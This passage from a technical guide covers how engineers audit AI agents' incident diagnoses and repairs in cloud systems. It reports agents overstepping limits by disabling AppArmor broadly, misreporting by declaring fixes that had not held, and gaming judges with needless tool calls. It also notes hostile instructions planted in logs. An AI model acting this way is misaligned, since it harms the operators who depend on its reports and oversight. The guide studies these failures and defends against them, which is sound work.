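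Past incidents may contain too few examples of each mistake, so the team can also plant errors in copies of good trajectories. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes nine ways to damage a trajectory, including cutting it off halfway, corrupting an argument and inventing a tool. In the currency service log, an engineer could make one of these changes per copy:

- Delete the call that lists the Pods' labels, but keep the diagnosis.
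- Query the endpoints in the wrong namespace, and record the empty result that this returns.
- Shift the times in the frontend's error log by one hour.
- Add a log line to the final report that no tool returned.

The reviewer should judge both the damaged copy and the original. The useful score is the share of damaged copies it flags minus the share of originals it flags, which Mohammadi calls paired discrimination. In that study, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also flagged every correct run, so its score was about zero.

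The team also needs plenty of correct trajectories. The better reviewer in the same study raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of live investigations were faulty, almost half of its flags would be false alarms.

Planted errors can be easier to detect than real ones. The reviewer caught 44 of 50 runs in which Mohammadi had cut off the agent's work early, but only 6 of the 13 failures that an agent made on its own. All seven it missed ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, and none of the planted errors did. This is a small sample, and the agent and the reviewer ran on the same model. Still, a team should add each real failure its reviewer misses to the test set.

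Another test is to pad a bad investigation with irrelevant queries and check that the reviewer's verdict stays the same. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found that some judges treated more tool use as more helpful, so an agent could win approval by making unnecessary calls.

The measured rates are also useful for estimating how often the agent is wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into the estimate instead of treating its verdicts as the truth. A simple version of this idea is:

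Estimated share of wrong diagnoses = (share flagged − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In the example, the reviewer flags 34.5% of diagnoses, and (0.345 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) gives the true figure of 30%. But if shared blind spots have cut detection to 40% and the team doesn't know it, the reviewer flags 22.5%, and the formula gives about 12%. The team should therefore repeat the measurement whenever the agent's or the reviewer's model changes.

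### Where to place checks in a long investigation

Reviewers become less reliable as trajectories get longer. *DeFA* (2026) presents a method for locating the step that caused an agent's failure. With GLM-5.2, the method found the exact step in 45.8% of trajectories with 11–32 steps, but in 17.2% of those with 33–130 steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy in finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of trajectories. A Gemini model's accuracy fell less when it reasoned before answering.

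A reviewer's accuracy also depends on how much text it has to read. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, judges' accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Some of those judges had to read two trajectories at once, which made the task harder. Ten typical tool results from Cloud-OpsBench total very roughly 15,000 tokens, so a long investigation could easily exceed 32,000.

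Reviewing shorter segments is an obvious remedy. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) analyses mathematically where to inspect a process with many stages, such as a production line or a chain of reasoning. The earlier a step is, the less information the final result contains about it. If every stage loses information at the same rate, evenly spaced checks are best. Otherwise, checks should be closer together where the loss is fastest. The theory assumes that the process can be divided into well-defined stages, and nobody appears to have tested it on incident investigations.

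Information is easily lost when a controller receives only a summary of another model's work, so that handover deserves a check. Gopal and Krishnan's worked cases point to another place, the moment when an agent eliminates a suspect. In two of them, the agent had listed the right component with the right start time and then dismissed it for a poor reason. They suggest requiring the agent to name the reading that justified the dismissal. A team could begin with this schedule:

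| Point in the investigation | Check |
|---|---|
| After every tool call | Ordinary code checks the status, the component and the time window |
| When one model passes a result to another | The reviewer compares the instruction, the code and the full output |
| When the agent drops a suspect | The reviewer looks for the observation that rules it out |
| When the agent names a cause | The reviewer applies the evidence checklist and looks for untested alternatives |
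| Before a write action | The reviewer checks that the evidence still describes the current system |

The reviewer should not interrupt the agent over every mistake. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found an average of 7.6 errors in each failed trajectory, of which only one was critical. Agents repaired 62% of the others themselves. A reviewer can record a minor error and raise it only if the agent still relies on it when naming a cause.

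Feedback from a poorly informed reviewer can also make the agent's work worse. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a system revised its answers after comments from a reviewer that had not read the task's requirements, and the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. The share rose instead to 87% when the system received only an instruction to revise, and to 90% when it received an accurate list of the unmet requirements. For a diagnosis, the safest objection is one the agent can test, for example by listing the Pods' labels.

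## Deciding whether to act

After an audit, a diagnosis is often still only partly supported. In the currency service case, for example, the audit would not show whether the selector or the Pods' labels were wrong. Someone still has to decide what to do while requests are failing, based on how strong the evidence is and how much damage a wrong action could do.

### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When it fits | In the currency service case |
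|---|---|---|
| Act | The evidence is complete and supports this particular action | The change history shows that someone added env=production to the selector by mistake, so the engineer removes it |
| Act reversibly | One cause is clearly the most likely, and the engineer can quickly undo a small change | The engineer adds the label to one running Pod and checks whether its address appears in the endpoint list |
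| Gather more evidence | One more query could change the choice of action | The agent looks up when the selector and the labels last changed |
| Hand over to a person | The evidence conflicts, or a mistake would be permanent | No record shows whether these Pods should serve production traffic, so the team that owns them decides |

A small reversible change also tests the diagnosis. If adding the label does not restore the endpoint, the diagnosis is wrong or incomplete. But some effects can remain after the change is undone. For example, if env=production exists to keep test software away from customers, the newly labelled Pod could show them wrong prices until someone removes the label.

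A correct diagnosis can still lead to the wrong repair. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, recorded 302 injected failures in OnlineBoutique and listed valid repairs for each. Five language models with retrieval named the right service in 91.4–99.7% of cases but proposed a valid repair in only 36.8–60.3%. Even when the models they tested got both the service and the type of fault right, at least 39.5% of the proposed repairs were invalid. For example, if a service fails because a faulty rule stops it from looking up another service's address, restarting the service leaves the rule in place.

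When Qi and colleagues replayed one model's proposed repairs on a live cluster, all 146 that matched the list restored service, though some repairs outside the list might also have worked. Before approving a repair, a reviewer should therefore ask how this action on this target would remove the cause.

### How much evidence each action deserves

Reversibility is hard to judge. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 agent tools on five levels of reversibility, using rules that take a call's arguments into account. Their draft ratings differed from the tools' own labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. An AI-assisted reviewer matched their ratings for 75 of 148 tools, so a team should treat doubtful cases as irreversible. In experiments with files and databases, recovery depended on whether someone had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since.

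The table below starts with the repairs in Qi and colleagues' benchmark and adds two that are more drastic. Its evidence requirements are suggestions, since no study has measured the right thresholds.

| Action | Can the team undo it? | What it affects | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one copy of a service | Yes, by removing the copy | The service and anything it calls | Signs of overload, and spare capacity |
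| Restart one Pod that stores no data | No, but the replacement is equivalent | One copy, and possibly its logs | A plausible diagnosis, and saved logs |
| Raise a memory limit | Yes, with the old value, though Pods may restart | One service and its node | Readings that show the service reaching the limit |
| Roll back a deployment | Usually, unless the new version changed stored data | One service and its callers | A recent change, and no symptom before it |
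| Change a selector, route or address rule | The setting, but not requests already misdirected | Every caller of the service | Both mismatched values, and the reason for the current one |
| Move traffic to another database | Only partly, because the two copies may diverge | Most of the application | A complete path to the cause, no close rival, and a person's approval |
| Delete data | Only from a backup | Everything that uses the data | All of the above, and a backup that someone has tested |

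A change that is easy to undo can still affect too much of the system. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent software and model on 12 infrastructure tasks. While setting up storage on seven nodes, two of the combinations ran into a faulty profile for AppArmor, a security system that restricts what programs can do. They disabled AppArmor broadly instead of dealing with that one profile.

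### When an audit saves time

Auditing every diagnosis catches wrong repairs but also delays correct ones. The reviewer figures from the last section show when auditing is worth the delay. Of 100 diagnoses, 70 are right and 30 are wrong, and the reviewer passes 59.5 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. Suppose a right fix saves 20 minutes of outage, a wrong fix adds 40 minutes, each audit takes 5 minutes, and a rejected diagnosis saves no time.

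1. Acting at once saves 70 × 20 − 30 × 40 = 200 minutes, or 2 minutes per incident.
2. Auditing first saves 59.5 × 20 − 6 × 40 − 100 × 5 = 450 minutes, or 4.5 minutes per incident.

If a wrong fix costs only 5 minutes, acting at once saves 12.5 minutes per incident and auditing first saves 6.6.

The general rule uses *w*, *d* and *f* as before, for the share of diagnoses that are wrong and the shares of wrong and right ones that the reviewer flags. *S* is the time a right fix saves, *L* the time a wrong fix costs, and *A* the time an audit takes. An audit is worthwhile when:

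*wdL* > (1 − *w*)*fS* + *A*

The left side is the harm the audit prevents, and the right side is the good fixes it rejects and the time it takes. With the figures above, the two sides are equal when a wrong fix wastes about 30 minutes.

| Situation | An audit saves time if a wrong fix costs more than |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 30 minutes |
| The reviewer catches only 40% of wrong diagnoses | 59 minutes |
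| Only 13% of diagnoses are wrong | 73 minutes |
| The audit takes 1 minute | 13 minutes |

As agents improve, slow audits are worthwhile only for riskier actions, but a fast automated check still is for many ordinary ones. With the original figures, if a wrong fix wastes more than 115 minutes, acting even on diagnoses that pass the audit loses time on average, so the team needs a stronger check or a person to decide.

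The calculation assumes that every correct diagnosis leads to a correct fix, which is too optimistic. It also assigns no value to a rejected diagnosis, although an engineer can often use its evidence. Minutes are a poor measure of some harms, such as lost customer data.

### Separating permission to read from permission to write

An agent that cannot change the system cannot act on a diagnosis that nobody has audited. In March 2026, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, described a system that divides the work among four agents:

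- The Observer plans the investigation and decides what happens next. It has no direct access to the cluster.
- The Probe runs read-only commands, such as listing Pods or reading logs.
- The Executor makes changes, using only commands on an approved list. It can have the Probe check the current state first.
- The Compressor shortens the results before the Observer reads them.

Yang and colleagues tested AOI on the 86 tasks of AIOpsLab, a benchmark that runs on live Kubernetes clusters. Thirteen of the tasks required a repair.

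| Model and system | All tasks | Repair tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, basic ReAct-style agent | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Stratus | 43.0% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AOI | 58.1% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, basic ReAct-style agent | 57.0% | 76.9% |

The AOI paper credits the improvement to separating reading from writing. That may be part of the reason, but AOI also shortens results and remembers earlier steps differently from the other systems, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each difference. On the repair tasks, a stronger model without the separation had 10 successes to AOI's 7, though both models are now old. The results do show that an agent can work under this restriction without becoming less capable.

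The separation limits which component can make changes, but it does not make the diagnosis sound. A model still decides when to call the Executor, based on shortened results that may omit something important. A team can also enforce the separation from outside by giving the agent's diagnostic tools a read-only Kubernetes account.

Some commands that look read-only change things. In one InfraBench task, a database had crashed and its recovery log held the missing data. Opening the database to inspect it could trigger a routine clean-up that discarded that data. Thirteen of the 18 combinations made this kind of mistake at least once. Before running a diagnostic command on damaged storage, the agent should copy the storage and inspect the copy.

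### A fixed check before every write

An agent with write permission can make some changes, so software should check each one before it takes effect. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) uses the same deterministic code to check every proposed change to a Kubernetes cluster. The planner, which can be a language model or a set of rules, may propose only four actions: add one copy of a service, raise its processor allocation by up to 0.1 of a core, evict one Pod, or roll back a deployment to its previous version.

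The code then checks the format, the size of the change and whether the target is on a list of protected targets. Just before execution, it checks the current state of the cluster, including whether there is enough quota, whether an eviction would leave too few copies, and how many other repairs are in progress. For plans from a language model, the code also compares the target with the distributed traces. If the traces show that a delay comes from a downstream service, the code refuses a plan to add capacity to the frontend.

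Habibi and Leon-Garcia replayed 78 plans from three Claude models, the newest of them Opus 4.7. The check allowed 77 and denied one that asked for three extra copies of a service. In a separate test, it rejected every deliberately malformed or forbidden plan. The 77 allowed plans stayed within the limits but might not have repaired anything. In the live experiments, each plan also needed approval, but the test software approved any plan that passed the check.

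A check can also examine the exact command. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, September 2026) tests such a check on 9,930 shell commands for 482 programs. One-fifth of the commands were valid. The rest named a program that did not exist, had broken syntax or used an invalid option.

Two of the checks are exact. The shell's parser tests the syntax, and a lookup shows whether the program exists. Together they caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. Comparing options with each program's help text raised detection to 95.8%, but it also flagged 10.0% of valid commands, because help texts are hard to parse and the software missed some real options. When the software gave no verdict on one ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% without reducing detection. Althoubi recommends blocking a command only if it fails an exact check, and showing a warning if it fails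 any other check. A typical check took less than 3 milliseconds.

File edits also need checks, because many repairs change a configuration file. Althoubi applied 640 edits to Python files, including some whose lines had shifted since the agent read them. Edits that specified line numbers overwrote the wrong text in 99.1% of cases when the lines had shifted by one, with no error message. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never overwrote the wrong text, provided the software refused ambiguous matches. An agent that changes a selector should therefore quote the current value, so that the edit fails if someone else has already changed it.

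These checks establish only that a command is valid. A well-formed command to restart the cart service would pass even when the fault is in the inventory service, so the evidence checklist has to cover whether running the command is a good idea.

### What blocking an action costs

An agent may fail its task after a verifier blocks an action, even if the verifier was right. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 2,970 simulated customer service conversations about flights and retail orders. It compared a basic agent with one that planned first and had a verifier check each action against the company's rules. The same model played all the roles. A success counted as safe only if the agent had broken no rule.

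| Model and domain | Success without verifier | Success with verifier | Safe success without verifier | Safe success with verifier | Tokens with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times as many |
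| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times as many |

Overall success fell by at most 3.4 percentage points, which is small compared with the variation between runs. The bigger problem was that agents rarely found an acceptable alternative when the verifier blocked a proposal. Sah and colleagues report that agents succeeded after a block in at most 21% of cases, and almost never in the hardest retail tasks. In the retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals, but safe success stayed below 1%.

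The software also had an unsafe default. After three rejections in a row, it let the last rejected action through so that the conversation could continue. This happened in only 28 runs, but a system that controls production should keep blocking the action and call in a person.

Both models are small, and booking flights differs from repairing a cluster. With a stronger model and a simpler rule, enforcement can reduce task completion much less. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes a test with DeepSeek-v4-Pro in which software intercepted any write call that came before a required verification step and told the agent to verify first. None of 467 write calls ran before verification, compared with 4.3% without the rule. The agent completed 49.0% of tasks with the rule and 46.2% without it, which is not a meaningful difference.

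*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found a gain on airline tasks with checks that read the relevant database record before each change and return a specific reason when they block it. For a cloud incident, the reason could be "call 5 is missing: list the Pods' labels", so the agent would know what to do next.

### Preparing the rollback

The best time to plan a rollback is before making the change, while the old state still exists. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for security teams, requires the agent to write a reversal script for every action it proposes and attaches the script to the incident ticket. The agent can take reversible actions on its own, such as ending a user's session, but needs a person's approval for anything permanent.

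In longer repairs, the order in which actions are undone matters. *POLAR* (2026) describes how Stratus, whose rollback mechanism helped it in SREGym, keeps a stack of its actions so that a separate agent can undo them, starting with the most recent. After each group of actions, Stratus uses a measure of severity to decide whether to keep or reverse the changes.

The trigger for a rollback needs as much thought as the script. ARBITER saves the old settings and restores them automatically if Pods stop being ready, but it does this only when it adds a copy or changes a processor allocation. A Pod can also be ready while users' requests fail. In the currency service case, all the Pods were healthy throughout the incident, so this trigger would not have started a rollback. A better trigger would be based on the frontend's failed calls.

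A rollback can itself do damage if someone has changed the same setting since the agent did, because restoring the old value would erase the newer change. The rollback script should therefore compare the current value with the one the agent set and stop if they differ.

Effects outside the system are the hardest to reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that few systems support any kind of rollback, and even fewer can undo an external effect such as a payment. If a repair makes a service resend a backlog of orders, restoring the old configuration won't cancel the duplicates, so the team has to check for such effects in advance.

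### When the evidence could be false

Logs and tickets contain text from many people and systems. A log may repeat whatever a user typed into a form, and a ticket may state a colleague's guess as fact. Someone may also have written the text to mislead the agent. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of operations agents by Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), lists manipulated evidence and hostile instructions in text among the main threats. Checking that a quoted line exists does not catch these problems, because the line really is in the log.

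A write action needs support from a source that whoever wrote the log entry or ticket could not have altered. If a ticket reports that a copy of a database is corrupt and should be deleted, the agent should run the database's own integrity check. A second ticket or another line from the same log would not be independent evidence. An instruction in a log or ticket should never count as approval, which has to come through a separate channel that only authorised people can use.

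Fixed limits on write actions help because they apply regardless of what the model has read. Waghmare and Sufi tested their reversibility rules on 2,158 recorded agent runs, some of which included attacks. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their rules would have held all 29 actions for approval, while a simple distinction between reading and writing would have held 18. Their rules would also have led to nine more approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

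Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change systems. They propose a written contract for each level of autonomy, listing the permitted tools, required evidence, independent checks and rollback duties. A team can use these contracts to extend an agent's permissions one action at a time, as the agent's record on that action improves.

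### Checks after acting

A repair can look successful before the system has recovered. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 incidents in live applications, for a total of 3,000 trials. After the agent finished, software measured the service under continuing traffic for three minutes. It then restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again, and checked for lost data and forbidden changes. The best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials.

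In 1,638 trials, the agent carried out every step of the reference repair, but only 59% of those trials passed. Across all the trials, two problems were especially common, and some trials had both:

- In 782 failures, the repair worked at first but did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger.
- In 756 failures, the agent declared success while the service was still too slow or returning too many errors. Sometimes a queue was still emptying. More often, the fault had left damage behind, such as duplicate records, that the agent had not cleaned up.

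A single successful test can be misleading. Fu and colleagues built a version of one incident in which a hidden process reintroduced the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had fixed the problem. In each of those trials, it had tested the database only once, while the database was briefly working.

Agents also spoiled completed repairs. Some raised a database's connection limit to the right value and then raised it too far. When the agent made no more changes after completing the full repair, 69.6% of trials passed, compared with 53.0% when it kept making changes. Harder incidents may explain part of the gap, but the logs show cases where agents' further changes spoiled a completed repair.

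InfraBench found a similar decline from immediate recovery to lasting repair. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up. The checks came from different mixes of tasks, and only two tasks had clean-up checks, so the last figure is weak evidence about other incidents.

One of those two tasks came from a real incident at a university computing centre. Engineers had rebuilt a server that shared research data, and its new cryptographic identity did not match the one in the central registry, so clients could not download files. Some agents corrected the mismatch, which was the right repair, but made another server unreachable, and downloads still failed. A reviewer who checked only the diagnosis and the registry would have approved the result. Other agents restored the downloads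 but left the incident marked as open, which could mislead the next engineer.

After a repair, a team can run these checks:

| Check | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Measure users' requests under normal traffic for several minutes | A recovery that lasts only a moment |
| Restart one copy of the repaired service, or wait for the next trigger | A setting that does not survive |
| Look for backlogs and for duplicate or missing records | Damage that the fault left behind |
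| Test the services and servers connected to the repaired one | A harmful side effect |
| Compare all current settings with the saved ones | Forgotten temporary changes, or changes outside the approved scope |

The agent can collect most of these results itself with read-only tools. Its write permission should end after the last approved change, so it cannot keep adjusting a system that only needs time to recover. If a check fails, the team can restore the saved state or approve a new action based on the new evidence.

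## How engineers review agent diagnoses in practice

In most teams that have described their set-up, agents investigate incidents and people decide what to change. The accounts below, from Meta, Amazon, Anthropic and others, were written by the teams themselves, and some of these companies sell the tools they describe.

### Diviner at Meta

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates incidents in Meta's infrastructure, including the systems that rank and recommend content. The team reported in October that the agent had supported several thousand incidents, including several hundred severe ones. Alerts also triggered several thousand investigations a month.

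A lead agent splits each investigation into questions and gives them to separate worker agents. Every finding must cite evidence that a responder can retrieve, including the evidence's source, target and time range. The software sorts tool results into four kinds: data, a valid empty result, a rejected request, and a failure such as a timeout. Only data and valid empty results can count as evidence. Similar past incidents can suggest a hypothesis but cannot support a finding.

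Before Diviner reports a cause, a reviewer model compares the conclusion with the recorded evidence and turns unsupported claims into new questions. If gaps remain when time runs out, Diviner reports a partial result. It cannot carry out repairs, so responders decide whether and how to restore service.

After the incident, another model compares the saved trajectory with the cause responders settled on. Diviner groups recurring mistakes and proposes a correction, such as an extra step in a diagnostic procedure. Software then replays past incidents with and without the change, and the procedure's owner accepts or rejects it. More than 100 of these cycles produced about 30 proposals for new procedures. Ghosh and colleagues report early improvements but say they have not yet shown that the updates help with later incidents.

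Diviner named the exact cause in 45% of scored investigations and pointed responders in a useful direction in 60%. Its score for groundedness, or how well its claims followed from cited evidence, averaged 80%. It found the exact cause in 55% of infrastructure and network failures but only 25% of failures caused by experiments with new features. It often lacked records of what an experiment had changed, when and for whom.

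In groups of incidents for which experts had written procedures, incidents handled with Diviner's help took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation than those handled without it. In groups without such procedures, the reduction was 0–10%. These comparisons are observational, so differences in staffing or in the incidents themselves may explain part of the gap.

A controlled test compared the same Claude model with and without Diviner's software on the same incidents. Diviner raised the exact-cause score by 11 percentage points and cut average running time by 52%, but groundedness did not clearly change. The version Meta runs in production scored 11 points higher on groundedness than plain Claude, but the test does not show which of its features caused the increase. Strict evidence rules may therefore not be enough to make a model's claims better supported.

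Speed also affects whether engineers can use a diagnosis. Diviner typically produced its first useful hypothesis after 7 minutes and its conclusion after 15, and an experienced engineer may solve a familiar problem sooner. Meta now starts some investigations from early alerts, before the symptoms are serious enough to open an incident. In matched cases, this produced results about half an hour earlier.

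### The Kiro team at Amazon

The team that runs the service behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, uses an agent to investigate alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, August 2026) gives the team's account. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm reported that a model's responses were stalling. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had posted a diagnosis with supporting evidence and a recommended next step. It had narrowed the cause to a production bug or a capacity problem, and the on-call engineer typed a one-sentence decision on what to do.

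The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. Somarouthu says the rest, about one call in 32, can be made to require approval. Those calls may change something, and the percentage does not show how much damage one could do.

The team built trust by making the work easy to check and correct:

- The software logs every step, and every claim the agent posts links to the query behind it.
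- The team stores each correction once and adds it to all later sessions. It has made hundreds of corrections over thousands of runs.
- After a new kind of incident, the agent drafts a written procedure, which engineers review like code. The library has 107 of them.
- For ambiguous decisions, the agent asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree, although agreement can also be a shared mistake.

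The software that captures lessons once wrongly accepted whatever text was pending. Corrections need review too, because lessons go into every later session and a bad one could mislead many investigations.

The agent increasingly drafts code fixes and changes to alarm thresholds, but a person must review them, and the agent is still not allowed to deploy them to production itself.

Other teams also put approval near the end of the process. LaunchDarkly describes three agents that take an alert to a proposed code change. One of them reviews another's plan, and the software tags the engineer on call when the change is ready. LegalZoom's *Earning the Right to Act* describes an agent that posts proposed data fixes in a chat thread with "Approve" and "Reject" buttons. The buttons are convenient, but they also make it easy to approve a fix without checking the evidence.

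### Two accounts from Anthropic

Alex Palcuie, an engineer who works on keeping Claude available, gave a more sceptical account in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a conference talk from March 2026. Palcuie said Claude is "superhuman" at collecting data but unreliable at working out what caused a failure.

On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked Claude about a rise in server errors. Claude found that the failing requests came from about 200 accounts and that each contained exactly 22 images. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period from the same template, most of them still unused, and concluded this was fraud. Without Claude, Palcuie would have reported a software bug and not called in the team that handles account abuse.

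Claude repeatedly misdiagnosed another kind of incident in the same way. Anthropic's servers keep a cache of intermediate results to avoid processing the same text again. When they lose the cache, they reprocess many prompts, and the team's graph shows requests doubling just as errors appear. Each time, Claude concluded that demand had risen and the team needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. Adding the explanation to Claude's standing instructions helped with this kind of incident, but Palcuie says Claude still confuses correlation with causation in others.

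A reviewer could decide between the two explanations by checking the number of new user requests, counted before they reach the cache. If that number stayed flat, the lost cache is the better explanation. If it rose, the reviewer would also have to rule out automatic retries, which can increase requests after a failure.

Claude also jumps to conclusions when it drafts reports on past incidents. Palcuie's team tells it to insert a to-do for a person wherever it is uncertain, and treats the report as final only after people have resolved every to-do. The to-dos cover only the uncertainty that the model flags, so people also review the rest of the report.

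*Claude on call*, an undated account by an engineer on another Anthropic team, is more positive. It describes how Claude responds first to failures in the systems that test and release the company's software. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Engineers suggest hypotheses in the shared chat and review and merge Claude's code fixes. A separate agent can turn new features up or down automatically during a release.

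In one case, 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced the problem to a setting that someone had switched on that morning, and the engineer asked a colleague to switch it off. Three minutes later, Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. Switching off a setting is quick to reverse and tests the diagnosis directly, whereas adding servers after losing a cache could hide the cause. The team reports Claude's speed but not how often its diagnoses are right.

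### Errors that nobody noticed

A team that reviews only visible incidents will miss errors that trigger no alarm. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied 22 such failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system. They went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, even though the system had 4,286 software tests and 827 automated checks.

People found about 70% of the failures by reading the system's output and noticing something odd, such as a missing or unusually shallow report. Wu, who owns the system, then set aside 30 minutes a week to read its output as a user would. The 70% figure comes from one system with an attentive owner, and the study excluded failures that tests had caught. The figure may not apply to agents that diagnose incidents, but some of the mechanisms could affect them.

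In one case, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the software saved the error messages as input data for a model. The model turned them into a confident report about a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the user received as routine analysis. An incident agent could make the same mistake if its software stored a failed query as an observation.

In the 60-day failure, the operating system was blocking backups. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, and the software recorded their empty results as normal. Wu rejected six explanations before finding the denials in the operating system's log.

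Wu also tested new automated checks by breaking the conditions they were meant to protect. One check did not react, which revealed a bug that had caused 67 checks to run empty code for months.

An audit of the first 15 incidents found that the existing checks could not have prevented any of them. For 13 of the incidents, checks added afterwards blocked at least half of the relevant failure class. A checklist built from past incidents can therefore help prevent repeats, but a team also needs people to look for problems it does not cover.

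### Can a person audit a diagnosis at 3 a.m.?

Most of these set-ups depend on a reviewer who may have just woken up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated results and discount contrary information. People may follow bad advice or miss problems the system did not flag. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research that attributes this bias to limited attention, so tiredness and time pressure could plausibly make it worse.

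According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An engineer can quickly check a claim that no Pod has a certain label by rerunning one query, but a long account of how a failure spread through six services is much harder to verify.

People are especially poor at noticing missing steps. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants an AI's moral judgment about an image and a short scenario, with the AI's explanation. They had planted errors in some of the explanations.

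| Explanation | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

A confident tone made participants less likely to report errors but barely changed how much they said they trusted the system. Moral judgments are very different from cloud failures, but an ungrounded diagnosis produces the same kind of gap between the errors people report and the trust they express. An evidence checklist is therefore safer than asking a tired engineer whether the reasoning looks sound.

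Showing an AI's reasoning can also make people neglect their own knowledge. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people decide which job applicants to hire. Participants made their own choice before seeing the AI's recommendation. In the second half, they also received an important fact about each applicant that they knew the AI did not have.

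The extra fact improved participants' accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when they saw only the AI's recommendation, 16.2 points when they also saw brief reasoning, and 15.0 points when the reasoning was longer. An on-call engineer might similarly know about an unrecorded maintenance job but give it too little weight after reading the agent's convincing account.

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding before seeing an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Everyone in the hiring experiment decided first, so that study cannot show how much this helped, but it shows that deciding first does not eliminate over-reliance.

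Experience may make people less likely to accept wrong AI suggestions. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when participants disagreed with a wrong AI suggestion that came with a text explanation, those without AI experience switched to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those with experience. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies that found automation bias used online workers with little reason to check carefully.

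Too much distrust is also a problem. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. An engineer who rejects a correct diagnosis during an outage would delay the repair.

The format of the advice may matter too. In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed describes a study of nurses who used AI predictions. They performed 53–67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, but 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. With misleading AI, nurses did better when they saw its explanation without its recommendation.

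These experiments suggest that an on-call engineer can probably check a few specific claims at night but may struggle to find omissions in a long, confidently worded report. None of the experiments tested on-call engineers at night. Software should check the report for omissions before paging an engineer.

### Losing the skill to investigate

Reviewing a diagnosis also requires knowing how the system fails, and engineers learn much of this from routine incidents. In 1983, the human-factors researcher Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest cases and less practice for them. They therefore need more training than before, including regular hands-on work and simulations.

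Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, applies this argument to diagnostic agents. Kalache predicts that most incidents will become shorter, but complex ones will take much longer because engineers will be out of practice. Airline captains return to training or testing every six months to practise rare emergencies, and Kalache wants similar simulations for incident response. Kalache works for Rootly, an incident-management company that has helped develop such a simulation.

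Palcuie shares this worry but has no solution. If Claude suggests a rollback and an engineer simply approves it, the engineer may learn little about why it worked. Junior staff lose the easier incidents that would have prepared them for difficult ones. Senior staff may have less incentive to fix recurring problems that no longer wake them.

Reed describes an incident during which a team that knew little of the programming language Go had an AI translate code into it. Responders struggled to review the result, which caused a second incident. Reed estimates that the AI's code made the incident two to three times longer, but acknowledges that this cannot be proved.

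These arguments, analogies and individual cases give teams good reasons to keep practising, but they do not show how quickly engineers lose diagnostic skill or how much practice would prevent it.

### The case for letting agents respond first

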